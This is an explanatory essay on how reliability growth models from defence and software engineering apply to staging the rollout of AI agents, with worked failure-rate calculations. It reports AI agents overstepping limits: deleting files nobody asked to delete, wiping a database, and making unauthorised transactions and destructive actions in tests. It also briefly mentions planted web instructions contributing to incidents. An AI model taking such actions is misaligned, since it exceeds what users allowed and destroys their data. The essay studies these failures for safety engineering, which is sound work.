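# What reliability growth models imply for staging the deployment of AI agents

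## What is a reliability growth model, and what does staged deployment mean?

A reliability growth model is a statistical model of how a system's failure rate falls as engineers find failures in testing or use and correct their causes. Engineers have built such models since the 1960s, first for aircraft equipment and later for weapons and software. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of practice in American defence programmes, lists three uses for them: planning how much testing a new system needs, estimating how reliable it has become, and judging whether it will meet its target before it enters service.

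Staged deployment means expanding a system's use in steps, and taking each step only after checking the one before. Reliability growth models and staged deployment both apply when someone has to decide how widely to use a system whose reliability is still uncertain, as people now do with AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. A person has to act on a chatbot's wrong answer before it has any effect, but an agent can take the wrong action itself.

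### Counting failures

Unrequested file deletion is a good example because *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, January 2026) counted the runs in which it happened. The paper tested eight agents on 480 tasks that bankers, consultants and lawyers had written. Each agent attempted every task eight times, for a total of 30,720 runs, in a simulated office with mail, spreadsheets and an average of 166 files per project. No task asked for a deletion, but agents deleted files in 36 runs.

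A failure is an outcome or action that breaks a definition written down before counting begins. "The agent deletes a file that the task did not ask it to delete" is a good definition because two people reading the same log would probably agree on the count. The count depends heavily on the definition. The best agent in the test met every requirement of a task on only 24% of single attempts, so if an incomplete task counts as a failure, most runs contain one. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the American standards institute, leaves the choice of definition to the engineer and the customer. For agents, the definition has to cover side effects as well as results, because a grader who looks only at the finished task would miss some failures. The benchmark *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) includes cases in which coding agents removed the wrong file after skipping a check of which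 files depended on which, but still appeared to complete their work.

Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts failures, measured in hours, miles, flights or tasks. In this test it is 30,720 runs. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure at a given moment. The estimate from this test is 36 divided by 30,720, or 0.12%. The mean time between failures is the inverse of the failure rate, here 853 runs per deletion. Engineers say "time" even when the unit is a flight or a task.

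Estimating a failure rate requires both a count of failures and a measure of exposure, such as the number of tasks run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 97 concern Anthropic's Claude Code, 61 OpenAI's Codex and 37 Cursor. We can't tell from these counts which product damages files most often, because the reports don't include how many tasks each product ran. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) makes the general point that incident reports without exposure data can help classify causes but can't support a rate.

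It also matters which designs' failures are counted together. The figure of one deletion in 853 runs pools eight designs and describes none of them well. GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of the 36 deletions, about one in every 183 of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking made none in 3,840 runs each. Newer models have replaced these ones from late 2025, but the number of failures in a fleet still depends on both the failure rate and the number of tasks. A fleet is all the copies of one design in use at the same time, such as all the running copies of an agent. At one deletion per 853 tasks, a fleet that ran a million tasks a day would delete files in about 1,170 of them.

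Some of those deletions would do far more harm than others. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 31% were easy to undo, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved some permanent loss. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that in April 2026 an agent wiped a company's entire database in nine seconds. That agent and one that removes a stray draft have both "deleted a file that the task did not ask them to delete". Engineers therefore sort failures into severity classes according to how much harm they do, and count each class separately. They have to do this themselves because, as NIST notes of its own methods, the formulas treat a catastrophic failure the same as a machine setting that drifts slightly out of range.

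OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a count for an agent. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff in simulation, and an automated monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. The monitor flagged about one task in seven at severity 1 or 2, but only 34 tasks, roughly one in 1,600, at severity 3 and none at 4, so there is less evidence about the more harmful failures.

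### Failures as a random process

A rate of one in 853 does not mean that every 853rd task goes wrong. The usual description of failures that arrive at random is the Poisson process. It rests on three conditions, which the Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for weapons programmes, sets out: the numbers of failures in separate stretches of use are independent of each other, the chance of one failure in a very short stretch is proportional to its length, and the chance of two in that stretch is negligible. If the rate is a constant λ, the expected number of failures M after an amount of exposure t is

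M(t) = λt

If an agent averages one deletion per 853 tasks, then over 853 tasks it has about a 37% chance of making no deletions, a 37% chance of making exactly one, and a 26% chance of making two or more. About one time in ten, it would get through 2,000 tasks without a deletion, and its owner might well conclude that it never deletes anything.

The same model can expose a bad assumption. If all eight agents in the APEX test had shared one rate, each would have expected 4.5 deletions, and any given agent would have had about a 1% chance of making none. Three made none and one made 21, so a single rate cannot be right. (The eight runs on each task were repeats, which strains the condition of independence, though hardly enough to explain a gap that wide.)

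Once engineers start fixing faults, the rate no longer stays put. The changing-rate version, which textbooks call the nonhomogeneous Poisson process, replaces the constant with λ(s), the rate at the moment when exposure has reached s, and adds the rate up over the whole stretch of use:

M(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds

Suppose a developer halves the deletion rate after the first 10,000 tasks. The expected number of deletions is then about 12 in the first 10,000 tasks and about 6 in the next 10,000, compared with about 23 over all 20,000 tasks for an unchanged agent. Nobody can observe λ(s) directly, so people have to estimate the curve from a list of failures and the exposure at which each one happened. A growth model makes this possible by assuming a shape for the curve. The best-known ones, the Duane and Crow models, assume that the rate falls as a power of exposure.

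### Test, analyse and fix

The failure rate falls because people change the system. Engineers on American defence programmes call the procedure "test, analyze, and fix". They run the whole system, record its failures and trace each one to a root cause. They then change the design, software, manufacturing or operating procedure, and run the system again to check whether the failure has gone and whether the change has introduced a new one.

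The Department of Defense handbook distinguishes a repair from a fix. A repair returns a failed item to working order, for instance with an identical new part, while a fix changes the design or the procedures to make the failure less likely in future. By the handbook's definition, reliability growth comes only from fixes.

Several file deletions in July 2026 show the difference between a repair and a fix. The investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on a Mac to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and acknowledged giving the agent full access to the machine, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. OpenAI looked into a handful of such reports, and its employee Thibault Sottiaux, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, described a common pattern in which the agent ran with full access and without a sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can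 touch), tried to redefine the setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, and deleted the folder by mistake. Restoring the files from a backup would be a repair, but it would leave the next user just as exposed. For an agent, the fix may be retraining, a revised policy or tighter limits on what the agent may do, according to Pan and colleagues.

This kind of growth comes in steps, one for each fix. The largest steps tend to come early because, according to the National Research Council, the faults that cause the most failures are the most likely to be found, and removing them improves reliability the most. In a trial of a thousand tasks, a fault that causes one task in 100 to fail will almost certainly appear, while a fault that causes one in 100,000 to fail probably won't.

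A new version does not always have a lower failure rate. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, although the absolute rates remained low. GPT-6 Astra then drew about half as many flags at severity 3 or above as GPT-5.6 Sol on the same simulated tasks.

Reliability growth differs from the way ordinary products age. Growth comes from fixing a design, depends on the total exposure of all its copies, and stops when the fixes stop. NIST describes aging with the "bathtub curve", a plot of failure rate against age. The rate starts high and drops over the first weeks or months, stays roughly level for most of the product's life, and climbs at the end as materials wear out. Along the level stretch, parts fail at random and the constant-rate process fits. A product can follow this whole curve without any change to its design. Even the early drop,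 which looks most like growth, can happen just because defective units fail and leave the population. An agent's software has no materials to wear out. If its failure rate falls and stays down, the likely reasons are that someone has changed the agent or that people are using it differently.

A system's failure rate depends on its operational profile, the mix of tasks, users and conditions that it meets in use. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test and improve in the cold and then test in the heat. Its reliability may drop even though it has fewer faults than before, because the heat exposes faults that the cold did not.

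### What a stage can widen

Software companies call staged deployment a canary release. The company sends a new version to a small share of its users, compares its errors and crashes with those of the old version, and then widens or withdraws the release. Weapons programmes use a stricter version, the "exit criterion", which is a reliability value that a system must exceed before it may enter the next phase of testing. AI companies also deploy in stages. OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use it, then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available inside the company.

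A canary release usually widens one thing, the number of users. A stage for an agent can widen four.

Adding users increases exposure, but if the new users resemble the old ones, the existing failure rate is a fair guide to what will happen. Adding new kinds of task changes the operational profile, so the existing rate may no longer be a fair guide. For example, Vidgen and colleagues switched off web search so that others could repeat their test. Their figure of one in 853 therefore doesn't cover work on the open web, where an agent can meet hostile instructions planted in a page. Such instructions, in web pages and elsewhere, played a part in 21 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied.

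The third thing is permissions, which limit how much damage a failure can do. An agent that can write only to one project folder can ruin only that folder. In 42% of the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues analysed, the damage reached beyond the project, to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. Wider permissions can put the same mistake in a worse severity class without changing the number of mistakes.

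The fourth dimension is freedom from human approval. OpenAI tested its models in deliberately difficult office scenarios, with and without a policy that tells the agent when to stop and ask the user. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% and its rate of destructive actions was 2.9%. With it, the rates were 7.4% and zero. So a good record under human approval is weak evidence about how the same agent would behave alone. An agent can also gain this freedom without any decision by the developer. Zhong and colleagues describe users who tire of constant requests and either approve them all unread or switch them off.

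### The question

Whoever controls the rollout has to decide, based on the failures seen so far, how much more use to allow and how soon.

Staged deployment has two purposes, which correspond to the two that NIST gives for reliability testing. The first is to estimate how often the agent fails in each severity class, and how uncertain that estimate is. The second is to reduce the failure rate by finding and fixing the causes. Both require the agent to be used, since its failures can't be observed otherwise. But the two purposes conflict, because estimating a rate precisely requires a long run with an unchanged system, and every fix changes the system. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence about an AI system stays valid only while its configuration and conditions remain materially the same, so a developer who fixes faults quickly keeps making part of the record obsolete.

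"How soon" matters because failures increase with the number of tasks run, while fixes take calendar time. At one deletion per 853 tasks, a pilot running 100 tasks a day would delete a user's files every eight or nine days on average. If the fix took a week, roughly one more user would lose files in the meantime. A fleet running a million tasks a day would probably have its first deletion within minutes, and about 8,200 more before the same fix was ready.

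## How do engineers model a failure rate that falls as faults are fixed?

Most reliability growth models descend from an observation about aircraft equipment. In 1964 the engineer J. T. Duane examined test records for generators, hydro-mechanical devices and jet engines. For each one, Duane plotted the cumulative failure rate (failures so far divided by hours of testing so far) against the hours on log-log paper, where each equal step along an axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount. The points fell close to a straight line sloping downwards.

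A straight line on log-log paper means that one quantity varies as a power of the other. If N(T) is the number of failures by exposure T, then

N(T)/T = λT^(−α)

Engineers call α the growth rate. At α = 0.5, a hundred times as much testing cuts the cumulative failure rate to a tenth. Later programmes did not support Duane's view that 0.5, the most common value in the records, would suit any equipment. In the Department of Defense handbook's figures for systems whose use is measured in hours or miles, α averages 0.34 and ranges from 0.23 to 0.53.

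The cumulative rate overstates how often a system fails now, because it includes the failures of early versions. Anyone deciding whether to widen a system's use needs the current rate, which is the slope of N(T). Multiplying Duane's equation by T gives N(T) = λT^(1−α), whose slope is (1−α)λT^(−α). The current rate is therefore 1−α times the cumulative rate. If α is 0.4 and a system has averaged ten failures per thousand hours, it is now failing about six times per thousand hours.

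### Crow's statistical version

Duane's line leaves no room for chance. A few unlucky failures can change its slope, and the method offers no way to tell growth from luck. In 1974 Larry Crow dealt with this by treating the failures as a Poisson process with a changing rate. With β = 1−α, the expected number of failures and the current failure rate are

E[N(T)] = λT^β

current rate = λβT^(β−1)

The growth exponent β is below 1 if the failure rate is falling and above 1 if it is rising. If β is 1, the failure rate is constant and equal to λ. Engineers call this model the Crow model, the power law model or Crow-AMSAA. AMSAA is the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, which popularised the model. It is still a standard option in statistical software such as JMP, and analysts have fitted it to the records of self-driving cars.

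Suppose a test stops at exposure T after n failures, which happened at exposures t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ. The estimates are

β = n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ)

λ = n / T^β

The term ln(T/tᵢ) is large for an early failure and close to zero for one near the end of the test. If the failures are spread evenly over the test, the logarithms average about 1, so β is near 1. If the failures bunch near the start, the average is higher and β is lower. The formula for λ makes the curve end at the observed number of failures.

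ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, a software manual, gives an example in which engineers tested two prototypes side by side and modified them along the way. The hours of both prototypes are added together. At the first failure one had run for 1.0 hours and the other for 1.7, so t₁ is 2.7. The prototypes failed 22 times in 620 total hours, an average of one failure every 28 hours. The formulas give a β of about 0.61 and a current mean time between failures of 46 hours, so by the end of the test the prototypes were failing considerably less often than their average over the whole test. Exposure can be added up across a fleet of agents in the same way, as long as every copy gets each fix at about the same time. The model assumes a continuous measure of use, such as hours, but the Department of Defense also accepts it for separate trials if there are many of them and few fail.

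### A million tasks, then ten million

Suppose an agent fails 20 times in its first million tasks while its developer fixes faults as they appear. If the logarithms add up to 33.3, β is 20/33.3, or about 0.6. The average rate over those tasks is 20 failures per million, and the current rate is 0.6 × 20, or 12 per million.

If the agent stays on the same curve, it will have failed about 80 times by the time it has done ten million tasks (20 × 10^0.6), and its failure rate at that point will be 4.8 per million. Over this tenfold increase in use, the rate falls by a factor of 2.5 and the agent fails about 60 more times.

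Larger reductions take far more use. With β at 0.6, the failure rate falls as T^(−0.4), so reducing it to a hundredth takes 100^(1/0.4), or 100,000, times as much use, which for this agent is 100 billion tasks. A fleet running a million tasks a day would take about 270 years to complete them and would fail about 20,000 times.

Even this assumes that β is exactly 0.6, but 20 failures are too few to establish that. A 95% confidence interval for β runs from about 0.37 to 0.89. Cutting the failure rate a hundredfold takes about 1,400 times the exposure at the low end and more than a billion billion times at the high end.

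Engineers can estimate the current failure rate much more precisely than the rate far in the future. In one Department of Defense worked example, 45 failures in 300 hours give a current mean time between failures of 8.1 hours, with a 90% interval from 5.7 to 11.9 hours.

Crow's version also lets engineers test whether the power law fits. JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026), a page of the program's manual, demonstrates this on turbine-engine data that the model does not fit. Passing such a test is fairly weak evidence when there are few failures. In a Department of Defense example, an aircraft had 13, 16, 5, 8 and 7 failures in successive 20-hour blocks of its first 100 hours of flight testing. The fitted curve gives 14.6, 10.0, 8.8, 8.1 and 7.6 failures, and it passes the test. But a sudden drop after 40 hours, such as one very good fix might produce, would match the counts better.

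### The floor under the curve

On the power curve, the failure rate keeps falling towards zero for as long as use continues. Real systems stop improving sooner, because developers leave some causes of failure unfixed and rarely remove the others completely.

A failure mode is one mechanism by which a system fails. Engineers call it an A-mode if they do not intend to fix it and a B-mode if they will fix it once it shows up. They might leave an A-mode unfixed because it lies in a component bought from someone else. For a company that builds an agent on another company's model, some of that model's errors might be A-modes.

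The fix effectiveness, d, is the share of a mode's failure rate that a fix removes. In past defence programmes d averaged 0.70, and the averages for individual systems ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, although the Department of Defense notes that software fixes may do better. At 0.70, a mode that caused ten failures per million tasks still causes three after the fix. If A-modes together cause failures at a rate λ_A and B-modes at a rate λ_B, then even a developer who has found and fixed every B-mode is left with a failure rate of

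λ_A + (1−d)λ_B

Suppose the agent in the example started at 30 failures per million tasks, 3 from A-modes and 27 from B-modes. With d at 0.70, its floor is 3 + 0.3 × 27, or 11.1 per million. Its rate was already down to 12 after the first million tasks, so it can fall by only another 0.9, yet the power curve predicts 4.8 after ten million tasks, well below the floor. Getting below 11.1 would require more effective fixes or a decision to fix the A-modes too.

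The Department of Defense advises most programmes to assume that B-modes make up no more than 96% of the initial failure rate. With that share and an average fix effectiveness of 0.70, fixes can lower the failure rate to about a third of its initial value at best. This is close to what programmes have achieved, since their initial mean time between failures averaged 30% of the mature value. To cut the rate to a hundredth by fixing alone, B-modes would have to account for at least 99% of the failures, and the fixes would have to remove at least 99% of those.

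After a round of fixes, a system's failure rate is still above its floor because some B-modes have yet to appear. The Department of Defense illustrates this with a simulated 400-hour test in which all fixes are delayed until the end. The system fails 42 times, or once every 9.5 hours. Ten of the failures come from A-modes and 32 from 16 different B-modes. An older method, which discounts each failure by how well its fix should work, estimates a mean time between failures of 22.4 hours after the fixes. But new B-modes were still appearing about once every 31 hours when the test ended, and allowing for the unseen ones lowers the estimate to 14.8 hours. Under the simulation's settings, the highest attainable figure was about 20 hours, so the older method's estimate was higher than the system could achieve.

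Counting an agent's new kinds of failure separately from repeats would be useful. Even after the developer has fixed every known fault, the failure rate may be well above the floor if new kinds of failure keep appearing.

### Why the curve covers one phase

A smooth curve approximates stepwise growth well when engineers make many small fixes during a test. In most defence programmes, however, they save most of the fixes for a break between test phases, so the failure rate changes little during a phase and drops sharply at the break. A single curve fitted across both phases would overstate the growth within each phase and hide the drop between them. Analysts therefore normally fit the model within one phase, and combine phases only if their data fit the same curve.

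Test conditions can also change between phases. The National Research Council notes that laboratory tests can give a much longer mean time between failures than later field tests, so a single curve drawn through both could show reliability falling even though the system had improved. The Department of Defense starts a new curve when new conditions bring out a new set of failure modes. By that standard, letting an agent do new kinds of tasks would probably require a new curve.

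If engineers make no further changes after exposure T, then under the model's assumptions, failures continue at the constant rate reached at T.

### Growth rates in avionics

In *Reliability Growth Prediction*, a study for the US Air Force, Gates, Gibson and McLain (1986) examined whether engineers could predict a growth rate before testing began. They collected test records for nine avionics systems and thirty items of equipment, including navigation sets and the electronics of the B-52 bomber. Duane's line fitted reasonably well for about half of the records with at least five failures. Across those records, the growth rate α ranged from 0.097 to 0.644. Mature equipment showed little or no growth.

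The type of test made a difference. Some tests skipped the gentle parts of a flight, such as cruising, and concentrated on the harshest conditions. In these α averaged about 0.5, compared with 0.35 in tests that imitated whole missions. Gates and colleagues extrapolated a value of 0.2 for undemanding operation. Because α is an exponent, these differences have large effects on how much exposure a given improvement takes:

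| Conditions | α | Exposure needed to halve the failure rate | Exposure needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh, accelerated test | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| Imitation of real missions | 0.35 | 7 times | 720 times |
| Undemanding operation (extrapolated) | 0.2 | 32 times | 100,000 times |

If agents are at all like avionics, a developer who deliberately provokes failures will lower the failure rate with much less exposure than one who waits for them to appear in ordinary use.

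However, Gates and colleagues doubted that all of the growth in their records was real. Testing had to finish within months, so engineers usually repaired a failed unit and put it straight back on test. Fixes reached the test units several hundred operating hours later at best, and many weren't made until production, so they can't explain much of the improvement. Some of the improvement probably came from weak parts failing early and being replaced by better ones, which also causes the early drop in the bathtub curve.

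Cumulative plots can also make reliability appear to grow when it isn't growing. Gates and colleagues give the example of a system that fails five times in its first 100 hours and then exactly once every 100 hours. Its failure rate is constant after the first 100 hours, but the cumulative mean time between failures climbs from 20 hours to 71 by hour 1,000. The points look like a straight line on log-log paper, and Gates and colleagues put its slope at 0.43. One real item in their data, a radar interface unit, appeared to improve from 5 to 167 hours between failures. Seven of its 15 failures, including the first, came from a single design defect.

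Early luck also strongly influenced the growth rate, α. Items that happened to fail early tended to have a higher α. The time of the first failure and the length of the test together explained 87% of the variation in α between items, while no combination of equipment and programme characteristics explained more than half.

The models also described average reliability to date more accurately than current reliability, which is what a decision about whether to expand a deployment depends on. For the items that Duane's model fitted, its average error was between about 8% and 25% for the cumulative mean time between failures, but between 28% and 94% for the current one. Part of the larger error is noise, since some of the intervals used for comparison contained only one or two failures.

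Gates and colleagues preferred a different curve for prediction, which they called the IBM model. It assumes that a system starts with a fixed number of defects, K₁, that testing uncovers them in proportion to how many remain, and that random failures continue at a constant rate λ₀ throughout:

current rate = λ₀ + K₁K₂e^(−K₂T)

K₂ sets how quickly the defects turn up. Unlike the power curve, this curve levels off at a floor of λ₀. Software engineers use curves of a similar shape. The curve fitted well, but only two of the systems had enough distinct fixable faults to test it.

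### Planning, tracking and forecasting

A power-law forecast made before testing begins depends heavily on the curve's assumed starting point, which the model does not determine. Gates and colleagues consider a hypothetical system with an initial mean time between failures of 10 hours, an α of 0.5 and 2,000 hours of planned testing. The cumulative mean time between failures at the end of testing is 447 hours if the 10-hour figure applies at hour 1, but only 45 hours if it applies at hour 100.

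Defence programmes have often fallen short of their reliability targets. The National Research Council reports that 30% of 170 systems since 1985 had not demonstrated the reliability required of them. In a separate review in fiscal 2011, 9 of 15 systems missed their thresholds. A poor initial design or too little fixing can make a programme miss its target whatever growth curve its managers plan, so these figures don't show that the growth models were at fault. Systems that miss their targets can still go into full production. The Council says that systems often enter use without having demonstrated adequate reliability, and it blames the perceived urgency of getting new technology into service.

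The Council's experts considered the models reasonable for planning how much testing to do, provided that the assumed growth is plausible, and suggested taking β from similar systems already tested. They also accepted the models for tracking the reliability achieved so far, if analysts check the assumptions, but doubted that the models do this better than ordinary regression. They did not support using the models to predict when a system will reach a required reliability, or how reliable it will be at a given date, unless someone first validates them comprehensively. They expected validation to show, in most cases, that the models cannot predict reliability beyond "the very near future".

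## What changes when the faults are in software?

The Duane and Crow curves came from work on machinery, which can fail because of a bad design or a worn or badly made part. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from design faults. *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) distinguishes a fault, the mistake in the program, from a failure, the wrong behaviour a user sees when the program reaches that mistake.

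A programming fault is present in every copy of that version of the program, whereas a cracked turbine blade affects only one engine. The fault causes failures only on certain inputs. Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* represents the possible inputs as an area and each fault as a patch within it. The fault's failure rate depends on how often inputs fall within the patch, so two groups of users can see very different failure rates from the same program.

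*Software Reliability Prediction* (Brocklehurst, 1995) points out that an unchanged program always fails when the same triggering conditions recur. Failures still look random because nobody knows all the inputs that trigger them or which input will come next. AI agents are less repeatable, since language models usually choose their words partly at random, but a fault in an agent can still have an average failure rate per task. The folder deletions of July 2026 are consistent with this, since the same mistake destroyed different users' files under similar conditions.

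A developer can remove a software fault from every copy with one update, whereas replacing a part in machines already sold is expensive. Each copy in a fleet therefore benefits from failures in all the others once it receives the fixes.

### Two models of debugging

Goel and Okumoto published a standard software growth model in 1979. It assumes that a program starts with a limited number of faults, that all of them are equally likely to cause a failure, and that developers remove each one as soon as it appears. If a is the expected number of faults and b is the failure rate of each, the expected number of failures after exposure t is

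μ(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

The current failure rate is abe^(−bt), and each fix lowers it by the same amount, b. Gates and colleagues preferred the same curve for avionics, but with a constant floor.

Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, apply the model to 98 failures from 11 hours of processor time. The model estimated that 105 failures would eventually occur, which meant the testers had already seen about 93% of them. Its estimate of the failure rate had dropped by about the same percentage, from 13 per hour to 0.85.

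The Musa–Okumoto model assumes instead that some faults are likelier to cause failures than others. The likeliest tend to appear first, so each fix achieves less than the one before. More exactly, each fix lowers the failure rate by the same percentage, which is about 2% if the parameter θ is 0.02. With an initial failure rate of λ₀,

μ(t) = (1/θ) ln(λ₀θt + 1)

current rate = λ₀ / (λ₀θt + 1)

Under this model, the number of failures grows without limit. In *Software Reliability Growth Models*, a report on software releases at the computer maker Tandem, Wood (1996) accepts that no program has infinitely many faults, but notes that developers usually rewrite the code before finding them all.

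Suppose an agent starts at 100 failures per million tasks. In the Goel–Okumoto version below, the agent has 100 faults, each causing one failure per million tasks. In the Musa–Okumoto version, θ is 0.017, so both versions have the same failure rate after a million tasks.

| Tasks completed | Goel–Okumoto: failures so far | Goel–Okumoto: current rate per million | Musa–Okumoto: failures so far | Musa–Okumoto: current rate per million |
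|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 million | 63 | 37 | 58 | 37 |
| 10 million | 100 | 0.0045 | 169 | 5.5 |

After the first million tasks, the predicted totals differ by only five failures, less than the variation expected from chance. After ten million, the predicted failure rates differ by a factor of about 1,200. A developer could not choose between these forecasts from the early failures alone. They would also need to know whether the remaining faults are much rarer than the ones already fixed.

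### A few common faults and many rare ones

*Software reliability* describes an experiment in which researchers ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs and estimated the failure rate of each fault. The rates varied widely, contrary to the Goel–Okumoto assumption. The logarithm of the overall failure rate fell almost linearly with the number of fixes, as the Musa–Okumoto model predicts.

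Edward Adams found an even wider spread in a 1984 study of design faults that IBM's customers had reported between 1975 and 1980. According to Ladkin (2005), a third of the reports concerned faults that would cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months of operation, or 5,000 years. Hatton recounts that about 2% of the faults caused most of the failures. The data set is tiny, but Jones (2020) notes in *What do we know about software reliability?* that it is one of the few public ones to include usage, which IBM recorded because it charged customers for machine time.

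Customers could encounter such rare faults within a few years only because many machines ran the same software. A fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years of use will cause about one failure a year in a fleet of 5,000 copies. Adams could not count faults that no customer had encountered, so the true share of very rare faults was probably higher than a third.

Adams concluded that most of the benefit came from removing a small number of frequent faults early. Since a fix can introduce a new fault, a typical user of software that had been in use for a long time was better off waiting for a problem than installing every available fix.

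Mullen argued in 1998 that fault rates follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, explain how a program's structure could produce this distribution. To reach a given fault, the program has to take a particular branch at each of a series of decisions, so the chance of reaching the fault is the product of the chances of taking each branch. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve.

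Mullen's log-normal curve fitted Adams's data better than the power law Adams had used, and it also fitted the record of the Stratus operating system. The spread of the logarithms, σ, was between about 2.6 and 3.5 for seven IBM and Stratus products. Bishop and Bloomfield then measured how often each part of a 10,000-line European Space Agency program ran. Those rates were also close to log-normal, with a σ of about 2.5, but they departed from the curve at the extremes. Bishop and Bloomfield also checked 28 known faults, which were too few to show much about the rarest ones.

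If σ is 3, the most frequent 2% of faults cause about 83% of failures, which agrees with Adams's finding. In a program with 1,000 faults, fixing the 20 most frequent would remove 83% of the failures, and fixing the next 20 would remove less than 7%. The 500 rarest faults together cause about one failure in 740. Fixing any one of them has almost no effect on the failure rate, but it might still matter a great deal, because a rare fault can wipe a database.

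### A limit that holds for any mix of faults

In *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) derive an upper bound on the failure rate without knowing how often each fault causes a failure. They assume that every fault has a constant failure rate, that developers remove it after it first causes a failure, that removing one fault does not affect the others, and that no two faults cause the same failure.

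Take a fault that causes failures at a rate λ. The chance that it has caused none during exposure T, and so is still in the program, is e^(−λT). If it is still there, it goes on causing failures at the rate λ. Its expected contribution to the failure rate is therefore

λe^(−λT)

A very common fault contributes little because developers have almost certainly removed it. A very rare one contributes little even though it is probably still there. The worst fault lies in between, where the slope of this expression with respect to λ is zero:

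e^(−λT)(1 − λT) = 0

This happens when λ = 1/T. Putting 1/T back into the expression gives 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718, so no fault can contribute more than that on average. After a million tasks, the contributions look like this:

| Fault's failures per million tasks | Chance that it is still there | Expected contribution per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.37 |
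| 0.1 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.01 |

If the program started with N faults, they can together contribute at most

N/(eT)

For 100 faults and a million tasks, the limit is 100/(2.718 × 1,000,000), or about 37 failures per million tasks. The Goel–Okumoto agent in the earlier table reaches this limit at a million tasks because each of its faults has the worst possible rate for that much exposure. Any other mix of 100 faults would have a lower expected failure rate at that point.

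The limit halves each time exposure doubles. Getting it below one failure per million would take this agent about 37 million tasks.

The limit applies to the average, and a particular program can exceed it. A single fault with a rate of 1/T has a 37% chance of surviving to time T, in which case the program's failure rate is 2.7 times the limit. With 100 such faults, the failure rate is usually much closer to the limit, because 37 survive on average and more than 46 survive only about one time in 50.

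Developers may also miss a fault's first failure. If a fault has to fail d times before they correct it, the limit becomes Nd/(eT). An agent whose users report only one failure in three would have a limit of about 110 per million instead of 37. Knowing the spread of fault rates can lower the limit. For log-normal rates, Bishop and Bloomfield's 2003 paper replaces e with σ√(2π), which reduces the limit from 37 to about 13 per million if σ is 3.

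All these figures depend on an estimate of N. For ordinary programs, engineers can base the estimate on the number of lines of code. It is much less clear what to count in a trained model, or whether retraining removes a fault in the sense the formula requires.

The limit also assumes that the operational profile stays the same. In Bishop's example, a small program has two branches of equal length. If 99% of test runs take one branch and users then divide evenly between the two, the limit rises 17-fold. If the tests had covered both branches equally, it would not rise. Bishop also reports that the reliability of a commercial switching system dropped suddenly early in its use, perhaps because it had moved from field trials to full operation.

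### The record on real projects

Wood tested nine growth models on four Tandem software releases. The Goel–Okumoto model did best, even though it assumes that all faults are equally likely to cause failures. From the test data, it predicted that 33, 64, 23 and 10 faults remained in the four releases. In the first year of use, people found 34, 8, 20 and 9.

The large prediction error was for the second release, a preliminary version that very few customers used, so many of its faults may have had no chance to appear. Treating the second and third releases as one gave a prediction of 33 faults, and 28 were found. Wood also had to count test hours differently for the fourth release, and concluded that no single method suited every release.

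The predictions stabilized only late in testing. With 71% of the third release's test hours complete, the model predicted 109 remaining faults, but by the end of testing it predicted 23. Predictions also varied between models. The first release had 134 faults in total. At the end of its testing, Goel–Okumoto predicted 133 and Musa–Okumoto 160, while other models' predictions ranged from 102 to 462.

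Predicting how many faults people will find in a year is easier than predicting the failure rate after a long period of use. A fault that causes a failure once in thousands of years will probably not appear in the first year's count, so a model that ignores such faults can still get the count right.

Wood's results also depended on how the company measured exposure. Processor time worked well. With calendar time, the weekly predictions for the fourth release fell from 457 faults to 85, but the true figure was 51. The number of test cases also worked badly, probably because some tests took 24 hours while others ran at a hundred an hour. Agents' tasks vary greatly in length too, so hours of work or number of actions might measure their exposure better than number of tasks.

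Brocklehurst found that no single model was accurate on every set of failure data, and recommended running several and scoring their predictions as failures arrive. After each failure, every model gives a probability distribution for the time of the next one. When that failure happens, the analyst records the probability the model had assigned to a failure by that time. If the model is accurate, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most are small, failures are arriving sooner than predicted, so the model is too optimistic. Plotting the probabilities in time order shows whether the model's error is changing.

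The analyst compares two models by how much probability each assigned to the actual failure times, and favours the one that consistently assigns more. Which model predicts better often changes as failures accumulate, so one that has predicted well so far may not continue to.

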